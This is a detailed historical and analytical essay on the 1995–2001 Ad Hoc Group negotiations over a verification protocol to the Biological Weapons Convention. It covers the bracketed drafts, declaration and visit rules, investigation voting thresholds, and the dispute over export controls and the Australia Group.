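# The Ad Hoc Group and the verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, 1995 to 2001

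## The convention, the mandate and the bracketed draft

The Ad Hoc Group, a negotiating body open to every party to the Biological Weapons Convention, met in Geneva for 24 sessions between January 1995 and August 2001. Its task was to write a Protocol, a legally binding addition to the Convention that would let governments check whether others were complying. The Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, has no system for such checks. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft under discussion and the approach behind it, and the talks ended within weeks without adopting a Protocol. Participants and observers have disagreed ever since about how close the negotiators had come to agreement.

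### What the Convention bans

The Convention was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists 189 parties today. Under Article I, as given in *BTWC Text* (1972), the Nuclear Threat Initiative's (NTI) copy of the treaty, parties undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins whose kind or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The ban also covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict".

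Article I bans agents according to their purpose, without listing germs or setting quantities. Specialists call this rule the general purpose criterion. CBW Events, a service that reports on treaty meetings, explains that everything relevant to the Convention is prohibited unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. A state may therefore grow anthrax bacteria in a fermenter to make a livestock vaccine, but growing the same strain in the same fermenter to fill a bomb is a breach. The criterion extends the ban to agents nobody had thought of in 1972, but it also means that an inspector cannot tell what a fermenter is for just by looking at it. Much of the later quarrel in Geneva stemmed from this difficulty.

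Four other articles matter for the talks. Article III forbids parties to transfer the banned items to anyone, or to help anyone make them. Article V obliges parties to consult one another when problems arise. Article VI lets a party that finds another in breach complain to the UN Security Council, and obliges all parties to cooperate with any investigation the Council opens. Article X gives parties the right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful uses of biology.

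### From VEREX to the mandate

By the early 1990s it was clear that the ban alone had not kept states from building biological weapons. UN inspectors were at work in Iraq's biological facilities, and in 1992 President Yeltsin admitted to offensive work at Sverdlovsk, where anthrax had broken out near a Soviet weapons facility in 1979. Many parties wanted to start negotiating a compliance agreement at the Convention's 1991 review conference, but the United States blocked them. Ward (2004) writes in *The BWC Protocol* that the United States thought checking compliance with this treaty was extraordinarily difficult at best, and certainly beyond an international inspectorate. Kenneth Ward was deputy head of the US delegation to the Ad Hoc Group until February 2001 and gives a first-hand account of American policy. Because of that role and Ward's severe criticism of the Protocol, the account of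 other states' motives needs some care.

Washington was willing to accept a study. A group of government experts, known as VEREX, met four times in 1992 and 1993 to examine possible verification measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint". Pearson (1997), in *The Necessity for Non-Challenge Visits*, lists the 21 measures they considered. Twelve were off-site, from reading a country's scientific publications to satellite surveillance, and nine were on-site, including interviews, sampling and continuous monitoring by instruments. The experts judged each measure against six criteria, including whether it could distinguish prohibited work from permitted work, what it would cost, and how it would affect commercial secrets. They concluded cautiously that some combinations of some measures could yield useful information. Ward calls the results "vague and inconclusive". A US fact sheet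 kept by the Federation of American Scientists is more positive, and credits some of the measures with the potential to reduce ambiguities about compliance.

The Clinton administration then partly changed the American position. It still doubted that anyone could verify compliance with the Convention, but it concluded that a Protocol falling short of verification could deter violations by making biological activities more open. A majority of the parties asked for a conference on the VEREX report, and 79 parties attended it in Geneva from 19 to 30 September 1994, according to the BWC Special Conference's *Draft Final Report* (1994). Tibor Tóth, the Hungarian ambassador who would chair the Ad Hoc Group throughout, presided over the conference.

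The delegations arrived with different regimes in mind, and Pearson reproduces several of their papers. Germany, for the European Union, proposed a working group "on Verification" and wanted information visits to declared facilities, short-notice inspections and investigations of alleged use. The American draft was more modest, proposing on-site measures to strengthen confidence in the information states exchanged. Brazil wanted routine inspections kept to a minimum and confined to the most sensitive sites. The resulting mandate, quoted in Littlewood's *The Emerging Protocol to the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (1999), was "to consider appropriate measures, including possible verification measures", for a legally binding instrument. The word "possible" allowed governments that believed in verification and those that did not to agree on the same text.

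The mandate had four elements:

- Measures to promote compliance, meaning declarations, visits and investigations. The Western Group wanted these above all.
- Confidence-building and transparency measures. Earlier review conferences had agreed on voluntary exchanges of data, and this element would carry them into the new instrument. It lay close to the Western aims.
- Definitions of terms and objective criteria. Russia demanded this, Ward writes, as the price of its support for any mandate at all.
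- Measures to put Article X into effect. The Non-Aligned Movement insisted on this one, and some of its members later used it to challenge Western export controls.

The mandate has never lapsed. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) repeats the parties' assurance that their current talks do not "supersede, supplant or change" the mandate.

The Group worked by consensus, so every party had a veto over the finished text. Because the mandate had four parts, a state could withhold agreement on one part to win concessions on another. A state that cared mainly about trade could refuse to agree on inspections, even ones it had no objection to, until it was satisfied on trade, and a state that cared mainly about inspections could do the reverse. Ward describes only Russia and the Non-Aligned states using this tactic, but the consensus rule made it available to every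 party.

### How the talks worked

For its first two and a half years, the Group had no draft to negotiate. Delegations submitted working papers and discussed concepts, and Littlewood reports that some had no clear instructions from their governments. The Group missed the original target of finishing by the review conference in late 1996 and extended its deadline to the next one, in 2001.

Tóth divided the work among "Friends of the Chair", diplomats who each ran the negotiations on one subject and wrote up the results. The appointees came from different blocs. According to the *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (1997), in the autumn of 1997 an Iranian led the work on definitions, a Briton on compliance measures, a South African on investigations and a Brazilian on Article X. Of the 29 meetings in that three-week session, twelve dealt with compliance measures, three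 with Article X and three with definitions.

In March 1997 the Group produced a one-page outline, and in June Tóth presented the first rolling text, a draft Protocol that delegations would revise session by session. The Arms Control Association's *'Rolling Text' for BWC Protocol Introduced* noted that whole articles were blank, including the one on the organisation that would run the system. Delegations filled the blanks with the provisions they wanted and put square brackets around any text that someone disputed.

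A sentence on voluntary visits, from the BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (1998), shows how to read the result:

> Each State Party may [request] [volunteer for] [invite] [the Organisation] to undertake visits

The three bracketed verbs are alternatives, and a final text would keep one. A state that "requests" a visit seems to leave the decision to the inspectors, while a state that "invites" them decides for itself. "The Organisation" is bracketed with no alternative beside it, which means that delegations had not yet agreed that there would be such a body, or what to call it. "May" has no brackets of its own, so no delegation was disputing that these visits would be optional. But the whole scheme is inside another pair of brackets, which opens before this sentence and closes four paragraphs later, because at least one delegation had not accepted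 voluntary visits in any form.

Even text outside all brackets was not final. According to a note on the front of the 1997 draft, the text was "without prejudice to the positions of delegations" and implied no agreement on scope or content. A government could go back on an unbracketed paragraph if it disliked what was happening elsewhere in the negotiations.

According to Littlewood, the draft grew from 164 pages in its first version to 275 by October 1998, when it contained four competing definitions of a biosafety level 3 laboratory, the second-highest grade of containment. In a March 2000 interview with Arms Control Today, *Prospects for Progress*, Tóth said the number of brackets peaked at 3,200 in late 1998, about ten to a page. Negotiators removed more than half of them during 1999, which would have left fewer than 1,600 in January 2000. Progress then almost stopped. In *Hurdles Cleared,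 Obstacles Remaining*, an account of the spring 2001 session, Rissanen (2001) puts the number remaining at around 1,400. On these figures, delegations made a net reduction of at most about 200 brackets in well over a year.

The number of brackets is a crude measure, since a pair around one adverb counts the same as a pair around an entire article. Tóth gave a more informative breakdown in the 2000 interview. He said the provisions on confidentiality, national implementation and legal matters were close to finished. The difficult areas were declarations, visits and transfers, and the deepest conceptual differences were over thresholds and what some delegations called "basic definitions".

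### Definitions and thresholds

Russia started the argument over definitions at the second session, in July 1995, by proposing to define more than a dozen of the Convention's terms, including "biological weapon", "hostile purposes" and "armed conflict". Ward recalls a Canadian delegate asking whether the Soviet Union had violated the Convention because it did not know what the words meant.

A footnote in the 1997 draft sets out two views on defining the terms of Article I, both with serious arguments behind them. One was that definitions would in effect amend the Convention. Article XI has its own procedure for amendments, which bind only the states that accept them, and the Group had no mandate to bypass it. The other view was that a verification system needs such definitions, and that writing them would not amend the Convention. Inspectors do need some standard to judge by. A 1999 draft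 from the BWC Ad Hoc Group still carried both views in the same words.

One attempt to clarify the wording of Article I would have opened a gap in it. The rolling text had a bracketed definition of "hostile purposes" as the use of biological weapons by one state to harm people, animals or plants in another. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, pointed out in *The Meaning of "Hostile Purposes" in the BWC* (1999) that under this definition the second half of Article I would not cover a government making such weapons to use on a village in its own territory. Article I as it stands forbids this, because it applies "never in any circumstance" and nobody could call the purpose peaceful.

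Thresholds raised the same difficulty in numbers. Under a bracketed paragraph in the 1997 draft, states could store set quantities of listed agents for developing and testing defences against biological weapons. An annex showed how to calculate them. For a toxin, the permitted mass of material in kilograms was

m = (b × a) / (c × 1000)

where a is the effective dose in micrograms, b the number of doses a facility may hold, and c the concentration of toxin in micrograms per millilitre. The annex worked the sum for botulinum toxin with illustrative figures: a dose of 100 micrograms, a limit of 300 doses and a concentration of 10 micrograms per millilitre. That gives 300 × 100 / (10 × 1000), or 3 kilograms of material, containing 30 milligrams of toxin.

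The objectors' strongest argument was that microorganisms multiply, so a stock below the limit can exceed it within hours. They also argued that the amount a laboratory needs for peaceful work depends on the work, so no fixed figure can capture it. Even a small quantity can breach the Convention if the purpose is hostile, they said, and a defence allowance could hide an offensive programme. Exemptions for quantities in day-to-day use and for those used to make medical preparations further weakened the paragraph. Opponents added their own paragraph beneath it, also in brackets, dismissing thresholds as "of no value for this Protocol".

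Supporters replied, correctly, that the mandate itself named "threshold quantities" among the objective criteria, so the objection that thresholds lay outside the mandate looks weak. The objection based on Article I is much stronger. Ward complains that Russia wanted any facility below the limit to be presumed innocent, which would have created legal "safe harbors" for weapons work. The 1997 paragraph does not state that presumption outright, but a right to store up to a limit comes close to it.

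Ward goes further and infers that Russia meant to shelter a continuing illegal programme. Circumstantial evidence gives this some support. In the Group, the Russian delegation returned to the Soviet claim that tainted meat had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, despite Yeltsin's admission. But Ward qualifies the inference with "apparently" and "suspected", and the case against thresholds does not depend on it.

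In March 2001 Tóth issued a complete compromise draft, the composite text, in which he mostly avoided writing new definitions. Of the five basic terms negotiators had tried to define, he kept two, the weapons themselves and the purposes that the Convention allows, and took their wording from Article I. He dropped the definitions of "hostile purposes", toxins and biological agents. A new clause limited all definitions to the working of the Protocol. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) explain in *The Composite Protocol Text* that thresholds survived only as a reporting rule, under which states would declare, in broad ranges, the total biological material held at biodefence facilities, and no figure would mark the line between lawful and unlawful.

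Pearson and colleagues, who supported the Protocol, thought this a fair compromise. It addressed the fear of amending the Convention about as fully as any drafting could. But the two definitions it gave Russia after six years were ones Russia had already accepted in 1972. At the next session, the Russian delegation repeated that it attached "great importance to the inclusion of proper definitions".

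## Declarations, visits and investigations

The Protocol had no agreed quantities to separate lawful work from unlawful, so it had to rely on states disclosing what they did and letting others check it. States would declare their relevant programmes and facilities, and international staff would visit some of the declared sites. A state that suspected another of breaking the Convention could ask for an investigation. According to Brugger's *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text*, an organisation of about 250 people would run the system. Its Technical Secretariat, under a Director-General, would process declarations and send out teams, and an Executive Council of 51 states would make the contested decisions.

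### Declarations

States would first make a one-off declaration about the past. For offensive programmes, the February 2000 rolling text from the BWC Ad Hoc Group had three bracketed starting dates: 17 June 1925, when states signed the Geneva Protocol against the use of such weapons; 1 January 1946; and 26 March 1975, when the Convention came into force. Rissanen reports that China favoured 1925 because it would cover Japan's wartime programme. France preferred 1975. Tóth chose 1946, which the parties had already used in their voluntary data exchanges. This date excluded Japan's programme.

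A state would summarise any offensive work between 1946 and the date the Convention came into force for that state. It would give details only for the last ten years of that period (March 1965 to March 1975 for an original party), covering facilities that had weaponised or stockpiled agents and any use of the weapons. It would declare defensive programmes separately, going back ten years from the Protocol's entry into force. France preferred five years because that would mean less work.

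Every year by 30 April, states would also declare current activities. As Pearson and colleagues set them out, the composite text's declaration triggers were:

- biological defence programmes and their main facilities;
- maximum-containment laboratories, the highest safety grade;
- high-containment laboratories, one grade down, if they had more than 100 square metres of working area and either made vaccines or certain other products or genetically modified a listed agent;
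- containment facilities for plant pathogens, above the same size;
- work with listed agents or toxins that involved specified production equipment, certain kinds of genetic engineering, or aerosols;
- production of vaccines and, in specified circumstances, of other microorganisms and biological control agents.

Much of the bargaining was about who would carry the burden. Brugger explains in *Tóth Issues Draft BWC Protocol, Reactions in Geneva Mixed* that developing states wanted it to fall mainly on developed ones, which had most of the world's biological facilities. Developed states wanted to declare only the sites "most relevant" to the Protocol. The February 2000 draft gave four bracketed options, 10, 25, 50 and 100 litres, for the fermenter size that would require a laboratory growing a listed agent to report. Tóth's triggers for declarations were fairly narrow. Several European governments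 expected to declare tens of facilities each, according to Pearson and colleagues, whereas Britain had declared more than 550 plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Delegations found it harder to agree on biodefence. Defensive research can look much like the early stages of a weapons programme, so some delegations wanted states to declare all of it. The United States, which had a large biodefence programme, cited national security and sought to limit declarations to research and development. One bracketed option in the rolling text covered every facility involved in biodefence. Another covered only those with at least five person-years of technical and scientific work, plus some smaller ones if a state had few facilities to report.

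Tóth asked for a summary of the whole programme, including testing and evaluation, but for details only of the more important laboratories. Under the formula he explained to delegations, a state would declare each facility working on pathogenicity, virulence, toxins or airborne agents if it had more than 15 staff or used 15 person-years of effort. A state with fewer than ten such facilities would instead declare the largest ones, enough to make up 80% of the total effort. States would list smaller laboratories doing experimental work if they had more than two staff.

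This formula could treat identical laboratories differently. Suppose one country has twelve laboratories with 20 full-time staff each and a thirteenth with ten. It declares the twelve and only lists the thirteenth. Another country's whole programme is three laboratories with ten staff each. It must declare all three, because two of them account for only 67% of the effort. Rissanen records fears that the formula would put large and small programmes on an unequal footing, as it does in this example. The European Union complained that Tóth had focused on only some of the relevant activities. France wanted production covered as well, although Pearson and colleagues list production among the elements that the general summary had to include.

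States also needed a reason to file on time, since their record in the voluntary exchanges was patchy. Delegations disagreed over whether penalties for lateness should apply automatically or at the Council's discretion, and Tóth combined the two. A state one year late with its initial declarations, or six months late with an annual one, would automatically lose access to other states' declarations. The Council could then add any of three further penalties. After two years, or one year for an annual declaration, two more would apply automatically. The penalties included losing the right to sit on the Council and the right to vote in the Conference of States Parties, the organisation's full assembly. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no comparable provisions.

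### Visits

*The CWC and the BWC* (2000), an editorial in the quarterly journal of the Harvard Sussex Program, which researches chemical and biological weapons, argued that visits to declared sites had to be mandatory. If visits were voluntary, it argued, states would have less reason to prepare their declarations properly and less opportunity to show that they were complying.

The composite text provided for three kinds of visit. For a transparency visit, the Secretariat would pick a declared facility at random, with no suspicion implied. An assistance visit would take place at a state's invitation, to give technical advice or help with declarations. A clarification visit would address a specific doubt about a declaration, or about a facility missing from one.

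Delegations disagreed about what to call the random visits. The United Kingdom's *Random visits* (1998) proposed Protocol text under that title. By February 2000 the draft had both "randomly-selected visits" and "transparency visits" in brackets, and Tóth settled the matter by calling them "randomly-selected transparency visits". The dispute over the name reflected a disagreement about purpose. New Zealand, the Netherlands and Norway wanted the visits to improve the accuracy of declarations, while other states would accept only a general contribution to openness. The composite text gave the aim as "increasing confidence in the consistency of declarations" with a facility's activities, which was weaker than verifying the declarations.

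Negotiators also had to decide which sites to visit. One option in the rolling text restricted visits to biodefence and maximum-containment facilities. Tóth proposed opening most declared facilities to visits but exempting many pharmaceutical plants that made drugs and antibiotics, at least until the Protocol's first review conference.

The February 2000 draft had bracketed ceilings of 30, 75 and 140 a year for the worldwide total of all visits. Tóth chose 120. In a year that used the full allowance, transparency visits would make up 50 to 75% of the total, or 60 to 90 visits, and assistance visits 5 to 25%, or 6 to 30. Clarification visits would come out of these two allocations without reducing either below its minimum, so there could be at most 54 of them.

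Some states wanted transparency visits spread equally among countries, and others wanted them based on the number of facilities each country declared. Tóth made a state's chance of a visit proportional to the number of facilities it declared, with limits. No state would receive more than seven transparency visits in a year, and no facility more than three in five years. Every state that declared facilities would receive at least two in five years.

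In a year with 80 transparency visits, a state with a tenth of the eligible facilities would have a proportional share of eight visits, but the cap would limit it to seven. A state's proportional share exceeds the cap once it has more than 7/80, or 8.75%, of the facilities. Eight is an average, so in some years the draw would give this state fewer than seven visits. The cap would prevent other years from making up the difference, so the state's long-run average would be somewhat below seven.

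If a state had 140 eligible facilities and received the maximum of seven visits a year, each facility would be visited about once in 20 years. A state with a single facility would receive two or three visits every five years. Pearson and colleagues expected all eligible facilities to be visited over time. That is plausible for a country with a few dozen facilities, but in a country with well over a hundred, many could go decades without a visit.

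The host would keep much of the control over a visit. It would get 14 days' notice, and the team could have no more than four members. The visitors could bring instant cameras, but only the host's staff could operate them. The host was supposed to give the team enough access to do its job, yet "the nature and extent of all access inside the facility" remained at the host's discretion. If the host refused a request, the team could not comment on the refusal in its final report. This frustrated some delegations because other governments could not tell a full visit from a heavily restricted one. A host that wanted technical help could ask the team to stay up to two days longer.

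Clarification visits divided the Group more deeply. Brugger reports that many non-aligned states expected to receive more of these visits than Western countries would, and opposed both compulsory visits and visits to undeclared sites. China and Iran wanted states to handle doubts about undeclared facilities through ordinary consultation. The European Union wanted compulsory visits to be available for both declared and undeclared facilities. Tóth reported in May 2001 that one side still considered the clarification procedures "superfluous", while the other called them "the single most important activity in the Protocol".

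His compromise allowed a compulsory visit at the end of a long procedure:

1. A state that sees an ambiguity or omission in another's declaration asks for an explanation. The Director-General can do the same about the content of a declaration. When the doubt concerns an undeclared facility, the Director-General can only request a declaration, and a state that receives another state's query chooses between the special clarification procedure and ordinary consultation. Some delegates called this choice the "fork in the road".
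2. The questioned state replies in writing. Rissanen gives the time limit as 30 days; Pearson and colleagues give 20 days for the ordinary consultation route.
3. If the reply does not settle the matter, the two sides meet. The questioned state may offer a visit at any time.
4. If doubts remain, the Director-General may "suggest" that the state offer a visit. It has 21 days to do so.
5. If no offer comes, the Executive Council considers the case and can order a visit. It looks for consensus first. Failing that, a visit needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, which is 34 votes if all 51 take part.
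6. The state receives seven days' notice, and the visit follows the same protective rules as a transparency visit.

A state that used all the time allowed could delay a visit by 58 days (30 + 21 + 7), not counting the meeting or the Council's deliberations.

### Investigations

Investigations would examine suspected breaches of the Convention itself. A field investigation would cover an area where people, animals or plants might have been exposed to a biological weapon or to an agent released from a prohibited programme. A facility investigation would take place inside the perimeter of a particular site. The rolling text also included a third kind in brackets, for suspected illegal transfers, but Tóth dropped it.

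The main dispute over investigations was how to start them. Many Western delegations wanted a red-light procedure, under which an investigation would go ahead unless the Executive Council voted to stop it. Many non-aligned delegations wanted a green-light procedure, under which an investigation could begin only if the Council voted for it. Supporters of the green light argued that a red light would make the right to request an investigation too easy to abuse. For facility investigations, the options in the February 2000 draft ranged from a red light, with a three-quarters majority needed to stop the investigation, to a green light, with the same majority needed to start it.

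Tóth wrote five rules, all of which count only members present and voting, so abstentions lower the number of votes needed. The last column assumes that all 51 members vote.

| Subject of the request | Rule | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged use of biological weapons on the requesting state's territory | Goes ahead unless three-quarters vote against | 39 to stop |
| Alleged use on another state's territory | Goes ahead unless a simple majority votes against | 26 to stop |
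| Suspicious outbreak of disease on the requesting state's territory | Goes ahead unless two-thirds vote against | 34 to stop |
| Suspicious outbreak on another state's territory | Goes ahead only if a simple majority votes in favour | 26 to start |
| A particular facility | Goes ahead only if a simple majority votes in favour | 26 to start |

Unbracketed text in the February 2000 draft barred both the accusing and the accused state from voting. If both sat on the Council and the other 49 members voted, the thresholds of 39, 34 and 26 votes would fall to 37, 33 and 25.

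A state would have little trouble getting an investigation on its own territory. Getting one of another state would be much harder, even under the second rule, which is formally a red light. When a simple majority of those voting can stop an investigation, it ends if more members vote against it than for it, as it would under a green light. The two procedures differ only when the vote is tied or the Council fails to vote, in which case the investigation goes ahead under a red light but not under a green light.

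The Chemical Weapons Convention makes an inspection much harder to stop. Blocking a challenge inspection takes three-quarters of its 41-member Executive Council, or 31 votes, so 11 members can prevent a block by not voting for it. Under the composite text, a state that wanted a suspect laboratory abroad investigated would need up to 26 votes in favour. The Western European and other states would have 12 seats and Eastern Europe seven, so the two groups together could be seven votes short. Pearson and colleagues consider the two regimes comparable, and stress that under all five rules an investigation will take place "if the Executive Council so decides". That is true, but a red-light rule is meant to let an investigation begin without the Council having to vote for it.

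The Harvard Sussex editorial had criticised the three-quarters green light. It recalled the time when there was evidence against particular Soviet facilities, and doubted that a large majority of a diverse Council would have cast a vote that some would regard as an accusation. Tóth's simple majority demanded much less, but 26 governments might still have to take sides publicly against a powerful state. The European Union was disappointed not to get a red light for every case. China objected from the other direction, listing the decision-making on investigations among the parts of the text it found one-sided.

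Ordering a clarification visit required a two-thirds vote, although it was a milder measure than a facility investigation, which required only a simple majority. Judging by these thresholds alone, an accuser might find it easier to win a vote by alleging a breach than by requesting a visit, although an allegation would be a far more serious step politically.

Disease outbreaks needed separate rules because most have natural causes. Both the February 2000 draft and the composite text excluded natural outbreaks from investigation, and the composite text did not count reports that came only from the mass media as evidence. The February 2000 draft required a requesting state to give detailed evidence that an outbreak was connected with prohibited activities, and allowed the affected state to submit evidence of a natural cause. A bracketed paragraph went further and left the affected state to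 investigate "unusual" outbreaks. The draft does not identify the delegations behind these restrictions.

The natural explanation for the Sverdlovsk outbreak was disputed. In a similar case under Tóth's rules, a foreign government that suspected a leak from a weapons facility would have needed evidence beyond press reports and then the support of a majority of the Council to obtain an investigation.

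Once the Council had cleared a facility investigation, the state would get at least 12 hours' notice of the team's arrival in the country and would have to give access to the site within 108 hours of being notified. Up to 25 investigators could work there for 84 consecutive hours. A field team could have 30 members and stay 30 days, with access to the area within 48 hours of arrival. The area was limited to 1,000 square kilometres for human disease and 7,500 for disease in animals or plants, and could double only if the host agreed. The European Union wanted either no limit on the area or an easy way to extend it, as well as the right to take samples out of the country.

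If evidence in the field pointed to a particular laboratory, the team could enter it only after the Council or one of the states concerned had requested a facility investigation and a majority had voted in favour. A field investigation begun under the red-light procedure could therefore end without access to the laboratory.

Inside a facility, the host could use what negotiators called managed access. It could cover sensitive equipment, remove papers from view, log off computers, limit the time spent in a room, or let the investigators choose only some of the rooms to see. It could also refuse to let them take samples. The team and the host would negotiate over access, but the host had "the right to make the final decision". This concession later figured in arguments over whether inspectors could ever have caught a violator. In return, a host that restricted access had to make every reasonable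 effort to demonstrate its compliance by other means. Under the February 2000 draft, the investigators would also record how much access they had received and how far it had allowed them to do their work, so the Council would see any refusal in their report.

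## Export controls and the Australia Group

Rissanen calls transfers and export controls arguably the most controversial topic of the whole negotiation. The dispute arose from the Convention's duties not to help anyone acquire biological weapons (Article III) and to allow the fullest possible peaceful exchange (Article X). These duties do not conflict in principle, but an exporter often cannot tell which one applies to a sale. A government asked to sell a fermenter, for example, could fall short of Article X by refusing an honest vaccine maker or help to arm someone by supplying a weapons programme. Delegations disagreed over who should judge which duty applied.

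Western governments made their own export decisions under national law, and many of them coordinated their controls through the Australia Group. *Official BWC Ad Hoc Group Continues Work Without Substantial Progress* (Brugger, 2000) describes the group as an informal body. Its participants agree on which items to control, and each then decides on its own exports. The group is not based on a treaty and does not issue or refuse licences. But states outside it have no say in what goes on its lists, which was a large part of their grievance.

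### The case for multilateral controls

China, Cuba, India, Indonesia, Iran, Libya, Mexico, Pakistan and Sri Lanka set out their case in a joint working paper of 7 May 2001. The catalogue entry for the UN's *Working paper* (2000) lists the same nine states as sponsors of an earlier paper, dated 1 December 2000.

Some delegations began their argument with the right to peaceful trade under Article X and wanted to restate that right at the start of the Protocol. Proposals that the BWC Ad Hoc Group compiled in August 2000 include a bracketed promise never to use the Convention to restrict transfers consistent with its aims.

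The nine states then argued that selective controls denied them this right. In their view, a party could accept every obligation in the Protocol and still be "arbitrarily subjected" to restrictions that other parties did not face. They wrote that measures "based on exclusivity rather than inclusivity" damaged the Convention and discouraged states from joining. They concluded that the parties should negotiate common export rules and apply them through the Protocol's organisation, which would also settle disputes.

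The nine states did not give this conclusion enough support. Clearer national criteria, or a duty to explain refusals, might make controls less arbitrary without a common regime. In the exchanges Rissanen records, neither side estimated how much trade the controls had prevented. But some of these governments had a reason to want binding rules. Varma, one of India's negotiators from 1997 to 2000, writes in *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention* that India regretted accepting oral commitments of fair treatment on transfers during the chemical weapons talks and was determined not to do so again.

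Delegations had been drafting guidelines for transfers since at least March 1998, when they appeared in a draft from the BWC Ad Hoc Group. The proposals that China, India, Iran and Pakistan championed had three main parts:

- **End-user certificates.** Under bracketed wording in the BWC Ad Hoc Group's February 2000 draft, a buyer could have to state what it was buying, how much, for what use and for whom, and promise not to pass the goods on without the supplier's permission. An agreed certificate would replace "all existing ad hoc regulations" in the biological trade.
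- **Binding review of refusals.** If consultations failed, Ward reports, a panel of independent experts would decide by majority vote whether the refusal was justified, and every party would have to obey.
- **An end to separate regimes.** Parties would create no new "discriminatory" export control groups and would "invalidate the existing ones", which meant the Australia Group.

Ward was a hostile source, but other accounts support the description of the review panel. Italy attacked the proposal because it could let an international body overturn a national refusal, and Brugger reported in April 2001 that Iran was complaining that Tóth's text included no such power.

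In its own paper of 8 May, China added a common list of controlled items and a requirement to declare both transfers and refusals. Parties would trade freely with one another and, as a general principle, would not supply states outside the treaty. The Chinese ambassador, Hu Xiaodi, said that China did not oppose national export laws as such, but that states should abolish or amend any controls incompatible with the Protocol once it was in force.

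Ward suspected other motives, writing that Iran apparently wanted restricted equipment for a weapons programme and that all four leading states probably hoped weaker biological controls would lead to weaker nuclear ones. Varma's explanation is more ordinary and, for India, more convincing. India disliked the Australia Group but did not join Cuba and Iran in demanding that it be disbanded before the Protocol was concluded. According to Varma, India's policy was to bargain as hard as possible without blocking consensus, while China and Iran took a harder line.

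### The Western reply

Western governments answered that Article III made each state responsible for what it exported, so each state had to be free to refuse a sale. They also doubted that certificates would stop diversion. The buyer supplies the certificate, and a government with a secret weapons programme can sign one as easily as an honest government. Licensing officials therefore rely on experience and intelligence as well as the buyer's word.

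They objected to the review panel on grounds of secrecy. According to Ward, an exporter would have had to show the panel that the buyer was engaged in prohibited activity. The evidence would often have come from intelligence, and disclosing it could have exposed the source. The exporter would also have had to explain why it had not asked for an investigation of the buyer if it was sure. If an investigation had already found no conclusive evidence, the buyer would have said that it had been cleared.

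A lower standard of proof would have eased this problem, but the panel would still have needed some evidence, and the buyer would have wanted to see it. The nine states' joint paper conceded that governments had the right to "exercise discretion in their export decisions", but a panel that made the final decision would have left them little discretion in disputed cases.

On 8 May, Italy's ambassador called the fear that export controls would hold back poorer countries "excessive" and argued that exporters could distinguish suspicious orders from genuine ones with acceptable certainty. In Italy's view, a would-be proliferator probably already had a programme, so it would ask for "single, specific components or products", which would attract attention. Italy added that industrialised countries had a commercial reason to approve sales because the trade was worth a great deal of money. It also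 asked the sponsors of the review mechanism whether they would let an international body overturn their own export refusals when their national security was at stake.

Italy's point about components is weak, because a small public laboratory replacing one broken machine would also order a single, specific item. The commercial argument is better, but it explains why exporters approve most orders and does not help an honest buyer whose order they refuse. The question about national security was the hardest for the sponsors, because the panel's rulings would have bound them as exporters too.

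Rissanen records no direct answer to Italy's question about who would decide whether a particular refusal was inconsistent with the Convention or the Protocol. The closest is Hu's statement the same day that China accepted national controls but objected to those inconsistent with either agreement. This responds to the charge that China wanted to abolish export controls altogether, but does not specify who would judge whether a refusal was consistent.

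### Article 7 of the composite text

Western governments had by then accepted that the Protocol would include something on transfers. In March 2000 the United States agreed to remove the brackets around one section on them, but still disputed some of the language inside. Tóth, who had little agreed wording to work with, told delegations that there were "no nuances here as in other areas" and that the choice was between half a loaf and no loaf at all.

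As Pearson and colleagues describe it, Article 7 had five parts:

1. *Legislation.* States would review their laws on transfers, amend them or pass new ones where necessary, and report what they had done. Brugger gives the deadline for the first report as 180 days after the Protocol took effect for that state.
2. *Guidelines.* States would have to make sure that exports of dual-use items served only peaceful purposes. They could choose how, and the text suggested methods such as end-use certificates. It named four kinds of equipment to which the duty applied: certain fermenters, aerosol chambers, equipment for experiments with airborne agents, and instruments for analysing aerosols.
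3. *Notifications.* Each year states would report aggregate figures for their exports of these four kinds of equipment.
4. *Consultations.* States could consult one another about how the article was working or about the background to a request. A state worried that another had approved a dangerous export could take the matter up with the exporter.
5. *Review.* After the Protocol's first review conference, the parties would examine how the article was working. They would also consider whether restricting sales of the four items to non-parties would encourage more states to join.

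Article 7 left the Australia Group unchanged and set up no body to review export refusals. Iran, Cuba and Pakistan complained about the lack of a review mechanism, and Pakistan still wanted one uniform regime for all exports.

The European Union and Italy thought that even this text went too far. The Union objected to making consultations a formal institution, saying that comparable treaties did not go that far. Italy feared that buyers would gain "the power to interfere and question national export control decisions". It also saw no legal basis for restricting sales to non-parties. Russia, which often opposed the West in these talks, agreed that consultations could damage exporters' rights, but it wanted a list of controlled items in the Protocol.

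The case against consultations is much weaker than the case against binding review. In a consultation, the exporter would choose what to reveal and could still refuse the sale. It might face some diplomatic embarrassment, but Article V already obliges parties to consult when problems arise. Pearson and colleagues thought Article 7 a reasonable compromise. They argued that governments everywhere were tightening controls on dual-use goods, so expecting states to remove them was unrealistic. They also argued that exporters would approve more sales as they learned more about how buyers used the goods. On 11 May, after informal consultations, Tóth reported that the two sides' basic positions were still "very far apart".

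### A refused fermenter

Suppose a state laboratory orders a 500-litre fermenter from a company abroad, saying it will use the fermenter to make livestock vaccine. Both countries are parties to the Convention and the Protocol, and Article 7 covers this kind of fermenter. The exporting government belongs to the Australia Group. It has a secret report that military scientists work at the laboratory, and it refuses an export licence.

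Under existing practice, the buyer cannot appeal the decision. It can protest through diplomatic channels or ask for consultations under Article V. It can also look for another supplier, although other members of the Australia Group control the same kinds of equipment and may also refuse. The report behind the refusal remains secret, so even if it is wrong, the laboratory loses the fermenter and may never learn why.

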